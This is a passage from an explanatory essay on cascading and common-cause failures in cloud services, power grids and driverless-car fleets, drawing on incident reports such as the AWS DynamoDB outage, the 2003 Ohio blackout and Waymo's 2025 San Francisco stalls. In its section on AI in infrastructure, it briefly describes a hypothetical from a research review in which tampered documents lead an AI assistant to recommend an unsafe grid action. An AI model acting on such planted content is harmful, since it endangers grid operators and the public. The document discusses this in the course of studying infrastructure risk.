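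The address belonged to DynamoDB, a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses for many of its own services. DynamoDB runs on so many computers that AWS uses software to maintain its DNS records. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for where to send traffic, and three programs called Enactors carry out the plans. The Enactors run in separate locations so that the work continues if one location fails.

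AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of them collided. Call them A and B.

1. A picked up a plan, confirmed that it was newer than the one in force, and started to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. B picked up one of the latest and applied it quickly.
3. B began to delete plans that were much older than its own.
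4. A finally reached DynamoDB's main address and wrote its old plan over B's new one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check was now out of date.
5. B's cleanup deleted the old plan. Because that plan was now the one in force, the main address was left with no computers behind it.

The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so people had to fix them by hand. They identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

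It was reasonable to delete old plans and to run three Enactors in case one broke down. But with only one Enactor, this accident could not have happened. It was the kind of accident Perrow described, in which safeguards interact in a way nobody had foreseen.

The address was missing for about two hours and forty minutes, but the outage lasted nearly twelve hours longer because other services had fallen behind in the meantime.

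EC2, which rents out computers by the hour, failed next. Its management software keeps a kind of lease on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases ran out. Computers that customers had already started kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state, which it calls "congestive collapse". At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart the management software, which emptied its queues, and by 5:28 all the leases were back.

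New computers could now start, but the software that connects them to the network had its own backlog and fell further behind. Load balancers, which divide incoming traffic among many computers, test whether each computer is healthy and stop using any that fail. New computers without a network connection alternated between failing and passing the test. The repeated switching overloaded the testing system, which began to take working equipment out of service. Engineers turned off part of this safeguard at 9:36 a.m., and connections recovered.

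Unlike the CrowdStrike crash, the AWS outage was a cascade, because most of the later failures would not have happened if the lease software had kept working. It also spread between regions, which AWS keeps separate so that a failure in one does not affect the others. For a time, some users of AWS's Redshift data service could not run queries in any region, because a defect made the service look up their identities in Virginia. Dubie reported in Network World that the outage also disrupted AWS customers, including Slack, Snapchat and the software company Atlassian.

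A small failure locked legitimate users out of AWS's support center. The center had switched to another region as planned, and it could bypass the system that stores account details if that system stopped responding. But the system returned invalid answers instead, and the bypass didn't cover that case.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The lease problem is an example of a metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the event that overloaded it has ended. A trigger, such as a brief loss of capacity, causes the overload, and a feedback loop sustains it. Nathan Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), regard the loop as the root cause because many different triggers could have started it.

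*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A service can answer 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. A temporary disruption cuts its capacity to 600. Requests now take too long, so users' software gives up on them and sends them again. If it sends each request twice, the load rises to 1,400. When the disruption ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. Requests keep timing out and the software keeps resending them, so the overload lasts until someone intervenes.

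This can't happen if the service's normal load is below 500, because twice that is less than 1,000. Between 500 and 1,000, the service works normally until something disturbs it. Operators who see 700 requests and a capacity of 1,000 would reasonably think they have plenty to spare. The ten power lines carrying 92 units each had the same hidden weakness, but their safe limit was 90% of capacity, while the service's is only 50%. Few companies will leave half of their equipment idle to guard against a rare event.

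A server with a capacity of 1,000 can't answer even 1,000 of the 1,400 requests because it uses some of its capacity on requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

A long enough queue can stop AWS's software from renewing any leases. AWS did not publish its figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the software can renew 100 leases a minute and each attempt expires after ten minutes. If 500 servers are waiting, it finishes in five minutes. If 5,000 are waiting, it renews the first 1,000 before the other 4,000 attempts expire and those servers rejoin the back of the queue with new ones. Unless the software discards expired attempts, it spends the next 40 minutes processing them. By then the new attempts have expired too, so the software stays busy but never renews another lease. The solution is to empty the queue and then admit no more than 1,000 servers every ten minutes, which is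 roughly what AWS's engineers did.

Huang and colleagues classify four of AWS's 15 major outages over about a decade as metastable failures, though 15 outages are too few to support a precise rate. Cloudflare had a small metastable failure in November 2025. After engineers replaced the faulty list, a backlog of logins and retries overloaded its control panel for another 50 minutes, until the company added capacity. The retries that worsened the flood at Dyn formed the same type of loop.

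Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, welcomed Bronson's paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and people who study hospitals have long known about such problems. That criticism is fair, and it makes the idea more useful here, since Delta's trouble with its crews looks much the same. The crashed computers triggered the disruption, and the backlog of changes kept the airline in disarray after the computers were running again.

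Metastable failures matter to the comparison with financial markets because the length of their effects needn't depend on the size of the cause. A one-minute disturbance can leave a service in the same state as an hour-long one. They are also hard to find in advance, since the feedback loop that sustains them does nothing until the load is high enough. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, propose that engineers build mathematical models and simulations of a service to predict when it is vulnerable. They demonstrate this on one simple example, which doesn't solve the problem of protecting against unknown loops that Bronson and colleagues had called open.

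### November 2026

The largest cloud outage of 2026 involved both a common cause and a cascade. On November 12, most users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their mailboxes, and many other Microsoft 365 services failed with it. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Within an hour of the first problems, people in 74 countries and territories had reported trouble, and the outage reached governments, courts, airlines and banks, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as the cause.

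Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers through which users reach Exchange Online. The defect made a server stop responding under heavy load. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, who attributed this to "lock contention". Lock contention happens when many tasks wait for something that only one can use at a time.

Load was higher on November 12 because maintenance had taken some servers out of use, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the same gateways, and it was the busiest time of day in North America. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and healthy servers would have coped. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which had the same defect and could not handle the extra load. Kerravala (2026) writes in *Six days, six outages* that the failure spread worldwide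 when safeguards meant to contain regional problems did not work.

As with the overloaded power lines, each failure adds load to the servers that remain. Moving traffic away from a failed server is a good defense when servers fail for unrelated reasons, but when they share a defect that heavy load triggers, it spreads a local failure across the system.

The next afternoon, a network failure grounded planes across the United States. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, 17 of the 22 centers that control aircraft between airports became unstable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Kerravala puts that day's cancellations at 12,462 flights, more than Delta canceled in five days in 2024.

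L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the FAA's network, found that two types of router were incompatible. A recent change of one circuit from copper wire to fiber made the conflict worse, and the routers overloaded the network with messages. L3Harris had tested its equipment for years without finding the problem. The company has an interest in presenting the fault as obscure, and it didn't name the routers or their manufacturer.

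The FAA's network failed because two kinds of equipment did not work together. This further complicates Vinge's faith in variety, though CrowdStrike's customers suffered because their machines were too similar.

The ground stop also shows the value of slack. Leveson and colleagues described air traffic control as loosely coupled by design, and the FAA used that slack by holding planes that had not taken off. This delayed thousands of travelers that evening, but it gave controllers fewer aircraft to manage while their network was unreliable.

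### Are these failures becoming more common?

Kerravala lists six major outages between November 12 and 17, 2026, which hit Microsoft, the FAA, the business software company Workday, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. None was a cyberattack, and he found no sign that they were connected. Workday's outage came from an unintended link between its main databases and its disaster recovery systems.

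Chance alone can produce a cluster like this. If 100 outages of this size happened independently each year, six days would contain 1.6 of them on average. About one six-day period in 145 would contain six or more, which is roughly one every two and a half years. The figure of 100 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a major outage, so the cluster is weak evidence of a trend.

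Annual lists of the ten biggest outages can't show whether outages are becoming more common, because they always have ten entries. They are more useful for comparing causes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes drone strikes on AWS data centers in the Middle East, cooling failures, and a six-hour Cloudflare outage in February. The Cloudflare outage began when a routine cleanup job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. The job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Tuber and Trumic confirm in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that Cloudflare's own change caused the withdrawal and that there was no attack.

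Better evidence comes from *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) by the Uptime Institute, an organization that studies data centers. It reports that cloud services were available more of the time in 2025 but that the worst cases got worse. We would expect this if companies were getting better at preventing small, independent faults while relying more on shared systems. It would also fit Taleb's Extremistan, where a good average is of little use in predicting the next surprise. But this is one year's data, and a single bad event such as the AWS outage can determine how the worst cases look.

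The type of fault seems to matter more than the number of faults. Dubie quotes ThousandEyes' observation that equipment failures tend to stay within a region, while configuration errors usually hit every region at once. Two Microsoft outages in October 2025 fit this pattern. In the first, software defects crashed equipment serving Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and caused trouble mainly there. Three weeks later, a configuration change caused trouble worldwide. Configuration errors can spread this far because companies build their configuration systems to reach every machine they own, whereas a fire or a drone can damage only what is near it.

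Local damage can affect many people when organizations share the same data centers. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's three groups of data centers in London. Banks, courts, hospitals and Britain's Royal Mail had problems for about six hours. According to Haranas, Google traced the outage to the loss of power and then to faulty settings in a programmable logic controller, an embedded processor that operates electrical equipment. The settings did not require the controller to check both whether the voltage had dropped and whether a breaker had physically moved.

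## Can a digital failure spread through the power grid?

In the London outage, a problem in the power supply spread to computers. Vinge's idea that physical reality would become volatile depends more on whether problems can spread from computers to the physical world. The power grid is the best place to look for this, because it is a single physical machine that spans whole countries and relies on automatic devices to keep running.

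### How the grid protects itself

Grids mostly carry alternating current, which goes through 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. This frequency is normally the same across a connected grid because the large generators turn in step. Grids store little energy, so power plants have to produce electricity at the moment people use it. If they produce too little, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if they produce too much, it rises.

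Voltage is roughly the pressure that pushes current through a wire, and it differs from place to place. It depends partly on reactive power, the energy that motors, power lines and other equipment store in electric and magnetic fields and then return. Voltage rises near equipment that supplies reactive power and falls near equipment that absorbs it. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power.

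The wrong frequency can make a generator's turbine blades vibrate until they break, and high voltage can burn through insulation. Devices called relays therefore detect dangerous conditions and disconnect equipment within a fraction of a second. This usually benefits everyone, because a generator that shuts down in time can restart the same day, while a wrecked one may take months to replace.

But the rest of the grid has to run without whatever has just disconnected. If the frequency is falling because there is too little power, a plant that shuts down to protect its equipment makes the frequency fall further. If a line disconnects, its load moves to other lines, as in the earlier example of ten parallel lines.

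Relays can also disconnect working lines when the grid is under strain. Many relays divide a line's voltage by its current (Z = V/I) to get its impedance, which drops sharply in a short circuit. Suppose a relay disconnects its line when Z falls below half its normal value. A short circuit that halves the voltage and multiplies the current by five reduces Z to 0.5/5, a tenth of normal, and the relay correctly disconnects the line. But if the voltage sags to 90% of normal while the line carries twice its usual current, Z is 0.9/2, or 45% of normal, and the relay disconnects the line even though there is no short circuit. Other lines then carry more current at a lower voltage, and both changes push their Z toward the limit.

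### Ohio, 2003

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power, some for days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and to a program that had stopped working almost two hours earlier.

FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to notice changes on their grid. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The server it ran on failed at 2:41. A backup server automatically took over all the work, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. The bug that caused the stall was somewhere in about four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004).

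Technicians restarted the main server and thought they had fixed the problem, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working. The alarm system was still down, and nothing warned the operators of this, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

Starting at 3:05 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's largest lines sagged into trees the company had not trimmed and failed one after another. None was carrying more than its normal limit. People at neighboring organizations phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators didn't put them together. One operator had already dismissed a call about a line that briefly disconnected at 2:27. By 3:42 the control room knew the alarms were broken. Staff discussed restarting the whole computer system but decided against it, because the grid already looked too precarious to run without the functions that still worked.

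At 4:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, which was heavily overloaded. The relay had measured high current and low voltage and responded as designed, though the line had no short circuit. The task force considers this the last point at which anyone could have prevented the cascade. For the next three minutes the grid settled after each loss, but then the failures sped up. By 4:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

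The software failure mattered during the slow part of the accident, when operators had time to act but didn't know they needed to. At 3:05 the grid could still have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 pieces of equipment, and industry rules gave operators 30 minutes after a loss to restore that level of security. Once the fast part began, the alarms no longer mattered, because physics and relays spread the failure from state to state much faster than anybody could respond.

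Poor planning contributed to both parts. FirstEnergy had neglected its trees and had not done the studies that would have shown how vulnerable the Cleveland area was. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the grid's standards body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC, now Corporation), attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organizations. It does not count the software failure ("the alarm processor failed") as a cause. That is a fair way to assign responsibility, but operators with working alarms would probably have noticed the first lost line within seconds.

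Overloaded lines don't fail at once, because the metal needs time to heat up and sag. One smaller line in Ohio lasted 20 minutes at 160–180% of its normal load. The task force estimated that if the relays had not shut off the big lines so quickly, people might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to recognize the problem and act. It concluded that these relays greatly enlarged the blackout and sped it up, though they did not cause it.

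Some generators also disconnected too early. Their relays acted while the voltage was still at least 90% of normal, although a motor doesn't stall until the voltage falls to about 70%. A cautious setting makes sense for owners because they pay for a damaged generator but not for a blackout, and the same externality leaves cameras insecure.

The cascade spread most easily through areas with few transmission lines, where each line took a larger share of every surge. Denser parts of the network absorbed the surges and helped stop the cascade. This is consistent with Watts's finding that extra connections can make a network safer.

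### The data centers that left together

Unlike in Ohio, where a software failure hid a problem that had begun elsewhere, working software created the problem in Northern Virginia on July 10, 2024. Some 60 data centers switched to their own backup power, which suddenly removed about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand from the grid. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* gives the number of data centers, and NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains why they switched.

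At about 7 p.m. a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line and caused a short circuit. Most short circuits are brief, so equipment automatically disconnects the line and then reconnects it in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, and as equipment at both ends of the line repeatedly reconnected it, the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

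Data centers usually ride out a dip on batteries and return to the grid moments later. But many also count the dips. If they detect three within a minute, for example, they switch to backup power until somebody switches them back by hand. Bauer (2025) called this philosophy "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a presentation on the incident. The three dips in that incident lasted 166 milliseconds in total. When the third came, about 16 seconds after the first, roughly 1,260 MW of demand left the grid for hours.

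Reconnecting a line after a fault is sensible, and so is moving computers off a supply that keeps faltering. As in many of Perrow's accidents, the harm came from how the two safeguards interacted. The incident was also a common-cause failure, since the data centers detected the same dips and followed similar rules.

The physical disturbance was milder than the one in Ohio. The drop in demand raised the grid's frequency from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second, and it returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above its nominal level, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supplies reactive power. Grid operators had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not for losing this much demand at once.

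The same area had a similar event in February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer said 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On July 22, 2026, a single fault led about 3,800 MW of demand to switch to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. Wharton (2026) wrote in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that the likely reason was how the equipment responds to voltage dips.

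PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and NERC allows 30. The chair of PJM's operating committee complained that the data centers "are disconnecting too early". Their owners might reply that they are paid to keep computers running, and that backup power let them do so. NERC (2026) has also reviewed cases in which voltage dips made cryptocurrency mines reduce their demand, so the problem isn't limited to one industry's settings.

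The grid has absorbed these shocks easily so far, but the largest came only two years after the first and was two and a half times its size. The next one could be larger still if data centers keep growing without changing their settings.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. It was Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years and the first on its grid caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate, and the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents the panel's findings. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the full report in detail.

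In the preceding half hour, power had twice begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

Shortly after 12:32, large solar and wind plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, such plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to what they generated, whatever the voltage. When they cut their output, they therefore absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up.

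At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. It lost another 727 MW near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces almost immediately after that. Each group of plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Spain and Portugal lost synchronization with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the transformer disconnected, their alternating-current lines to France had disconnected too.

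The digital part of the failure was mostly in settings, and no program had to crash. Some plants disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand, and some disconnected instantly instead of allowing time for a spike to pass.

Rooftop solar systems made the problem worse. Each has an inverter, a device that converts the panels' output to alternating current and shuts down if the voltage gets too high. According to data from two manufacturers, these systems disconnected as the voltage on the main grid rose. Grid operators mostly could not monitor or control them. These inverters resemble the embedded processors of a digital Gaia more closely than anything in Ohio or Virginia, but they didn't need to exchange data to fail together, because they were all responding to the voltage of the grid they shared.

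Spain's grid was planned with very little room for error. Elsewhere in continental Europe, the upper limit for normal voltage on lines of this type is 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435 at times, but its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. This left a margin of zero to five kilovolts between the highest permitted voltage and the point at which generators could disconnect. Spain also had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but people had to switch them on by hand, and about 42% of their capacity was still disconnected at 12:32. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves for controlling voltage could have prevented the cascade.

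The last defense was an automatic system that cuts off some customers when the frequency falls. It operated as intended, but engineers had built it for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so it was a poor remedy for this failure.

The blackout led some people to question Spain's heavy use of renewable energy (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026), and the panel's findings only partly support them. Renewable plants did fail to counteract the rising voltage, but the rules allowed this. Several conventional plants that were supposed to help control voltage often missed their targets. According to the panel's simulations, adding more of the heavy spinning machinery found in conventional plants would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with Europe's.

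Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has an interest in who is blamed for the Iberian blackout. In June, Red Eléctrica (2025) recommended a review of the voltage settings at which generating facilities disconnect. It later denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. ENTSO-E, whose panel included a member from Red Eléctrica, did not assign liability.

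Some of the early losses may never be explained. About 208 MW of small wind and solar generation quickly reduced its output or disconnected for reasons the panel could not establish. In 2003, investigators also got no useful information about why 40% of the generators that went offline had done so. The records of these failures are less complete than those of the flash crash, where exchanges had a record of every trade.

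Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The blackout had disrupted telecommunications, and voice systems failed at some power plants and local grid companies when their staff needed to coordinate with the main grid operators to restart the grid.

### What if someone did it on purpose?

All three accidents involved equipment problems that no attacker caused. Someone could also hijack many heaters, air conditioners or other high-power appliances into a botnet and use them to change demand deliberately. In 2018 Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and H. Vincent Poor of Princeton University simulated such attacks on models of real grids. They found that the results could range from local outages to large blackouts (Hulme, 2018, *Researchers Find Power Grid, IoT Device Security a Dangerous Mix*).

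Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, objected that the Princeton simulations left out protections that grids already have. They modeled a large North American grid with those protections included. In their results, the protections limited most of the harm, partly by deliberately cutting off some customers. An attack could still cause outages, but a blackout of the whole system was much less likely than the earlier work suggested.

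The later model is more realistic, and the accidents in Virginia offer some evidence for it. They were sudden, unplanned changes in demand, and the grid withstood them. But the 3,800 MW that disconnected in 2026 was a small fraction of demand on the grid that covers the eastern United States and Canada, equal to about 0.6% of the grid's 2003 total. That total was roughly 600,000 MW, since the 61,800 MW lost in the 2003 blackout was about a tenth of it. The same change would strain a small or isolated grid much more.

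The 2019 result also depends on protections working as the model assumes. In 2003 they helped spread the failure, and in Spain they were built for a different problem. We can't predict from either accident how an attack would go, but both are reasons not to treat protection as a fixed safety margin. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* proposes a different defense, choosing each generator's output in advance so that a sudden change in demand would not overload any line, or so that operators could quickly clear the overload.

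### How rare are the largest blackouts?

If equipment failed independently, very large blackouts would almost never happen, because thousands of unrelated faults would have to coincide. The task force plotted North American outages from 1984 to 1997 by the number of customers they affected. Large outages were rare, but more common than a normal distribution (a bell curve) would predict.

Suppose outages that affect at least one million customers happen once a year, and those that affect at least two million happen once every two years. If each doubling in size halves the frequency, as in a power law, outages of at least ten million happen once a decade. If each additional million halves the frequency instead, they happen once every 512 years. The tail of a bell curve eventually shrinks even faster.

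Past blackouts look much more like the first pattern. The task force describes five blackouts between 1965 and 2003 that affected at least five million people, two of which affected at least 30 million. If each additional million people affected halved the frequency, blackouts affecting 30 million would be about 33 million times rarer than those affecting five million. These are only a few cases, which the task force chose for comparison, but independent faults would be very unlikely to produce them.

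A surplus of large blackouts doesn't prove that cascades caused all of them. A hurricane can bring down hundreds of lines without any of them overloading another, and weather caused some of the outages from 1984 to 1997. The data are also too old to show whether digital control has made large blackouts more or less common.

A fast cascade doesn't require digital control. The power grid was vulnerable to fast cascades decades before Vinge wrote about networks of embedded processors. In November 1965, a relay disconnected one of five lines carrying power toward Toronto because the load had exceeded a setting that the operators didn't know about. The other four lines disconnected within 2.5 seconds, and the failure spread until 30 million people had no electricity.

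Similar faults can end very differently, as in Watts's model. On July 2, 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly disconnected a second line, and two million people across the West lost power. A similar failure began the next day, but an operator saw the voltage falling around Boise and cut off some customers by hand, and the failure spread no further.

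## What has happened where AI already runs infrastructure?

Most of the automation in the accidents so far followed fixed rules. A relay compares a measurement with a setting, and Waddell & Reed's selling program set its rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Engineers can read such a rule and predict what one device will do, even if they can't predict what thousands will do together. AI systems get much of their behavior from training on data, so nobody can list in advance everything they might do. How much this matters for infrastructure depends on what operators let AI do without human approval.

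### How much does AI control?

Some AI systems only advise, some act once a person approves, and some act alone. In 2016 Google's data centers used AI to recommend cooling settings, which staff then applied. By 2018 the AI was adjusting the cooling itself every few minutes, within limits that a separate control system checked, and staff could take over at any time.

On power grids, AI mostly advises human operators. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of software that reads equipment outage reports for its staff. Relays and other rule-based devices still handle anything that must happen within a fraction of a second.

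The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024. About 55% of the AI uses that firms reported involved some automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Both shares have probably risen since. Trading programs have acted alone for decades, though many follow fixed rules and are more like relays than AI.

Cloud companies use all three arrangements. Cloudflare's model for spotting bots acts alone, since many websites turn visitors away based on its score. Engineers also use AI agents to change software and cloud systems, sometimes approving each step and sometimes not.

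Nobody has a full count of the AI used in critical infrastructure. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, that operators are adopting AI faster than methods for checking it are maturing. Some of this AI is "shadow AI", which employees use without their organization's approval or without any record.

Human approval can also fail to stop an unsafe action. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant recommends a switching action after an attacker has tampered with the documents it reads. The advice is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and the operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. The case is hypothetical, but the operators at Three Mile Island and in Ohio, who had no AI assistants, also acted on wrong information.

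Driverless cars are the clearest case of AI acting alone in the physical world. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars steer and brake with nobody in the driver's seat. Occasionally, when a situation is unclear, a car stops and requests advice from remote staff, who do not drive it.

### San Francisco in the dark

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they may also send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller blackouts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog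 that left some cars standing in traffic while they waited for a reply.

Waymo itself says that a surge of requests delayed the cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that the cars had coped at first but had more trouble as the blackout continued into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco, which covered the hearing, reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. and that Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages there, about two per car. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's transportation authority (SFCTA) refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, but it seems to have counted stoppages as cars.

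Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The average load was too low to explain the backlog. Seven thousand crossings in 11 hours is about 11 a minute, so even if the cars had asked about every one, each assistant would have had more than six minutes per request. Either the requests came in a short burst, or each took unusually long, or many of the assistants were busy with cars elsewhere. The connection may also have been poor, since the blackout knocked out cellular networks too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo has not published enough to settle this. It declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has relative to its fleet, or how long the stalled cars blocked traffic.

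When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue grows quickly. In a hypothetical case where staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive, 600 are waiting after an hour, and the next car has to wait 15 minutes. The cars can delay one another without communicating, because each request lengthens the wait for the cars behind it. Amazon's servers delayed one another in a similar way while renewing their leases.

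Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a company whose system treats each car as independent.

City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was the backup, but the surge in requests had slowed it too. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The transportation authority counts at least three cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters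 on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A fault in the power grid had stopped the cars, and one of them then got in the way of people dealing with the fault, though there is no sign that this made the blackout longer.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. He is mostly right, since Waymo kept the service going for hours, partly to let passengers finish their trips and partly because the power company expected to finish repairs sooner than it did. But the rule that made cars wait for advice was part of their design. A human taxi driver at a dark intersection may make a bad decision, but can make it without waiting in a queue for advice.

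Waymo responded with an update that gives every car information about power cuts, so that it can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the staff's workload, but it also takes people out of some decisions. If the new rule is wrong for some kind of intersection, every car will make the same mistake there.

### Wuhan

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan with no obvious external trigger, unlike the cars in San Francisco. Police blamed a "system failure", and Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Wang (2026) notes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that online videos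 showed other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind, but that nobody reported any injuries.

A hundred cars that stop together almost certainly share a cause, but here it might have been a server, a network or an update rather than a mistake by the AI that drives them. After the Baidu outage, China suspended new licenses for highly automated vehicles, which also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

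### The closed freeway

Waymo's cars, which were too cautious in San Francisco, have not been cautious enough on freeways. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June, after several incidents in which cars had passed ramp-closure signs.

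It happened again in November, when three cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car seemed to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted.

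The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A wider pause makes sense if cars in Phoenix run the same software as cars in Burlingame, because they could then make the same mistakes, whereas human drivers in different states mostly make mistakes independently.

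On November 20 Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for situations in which a person directs traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The June recall had concerned the same type of mistake, and cars were still making it five months later. Shared software should make repairs easier because one correction can reach the whole fleet, but only if the correction works.

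### Safer on average

Still, Waymo's cars have a very good crash record. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82%, or 841, fewer injury crashes. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% lower. The reduction was largest at intersections, where the cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404 for human drivers. It was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

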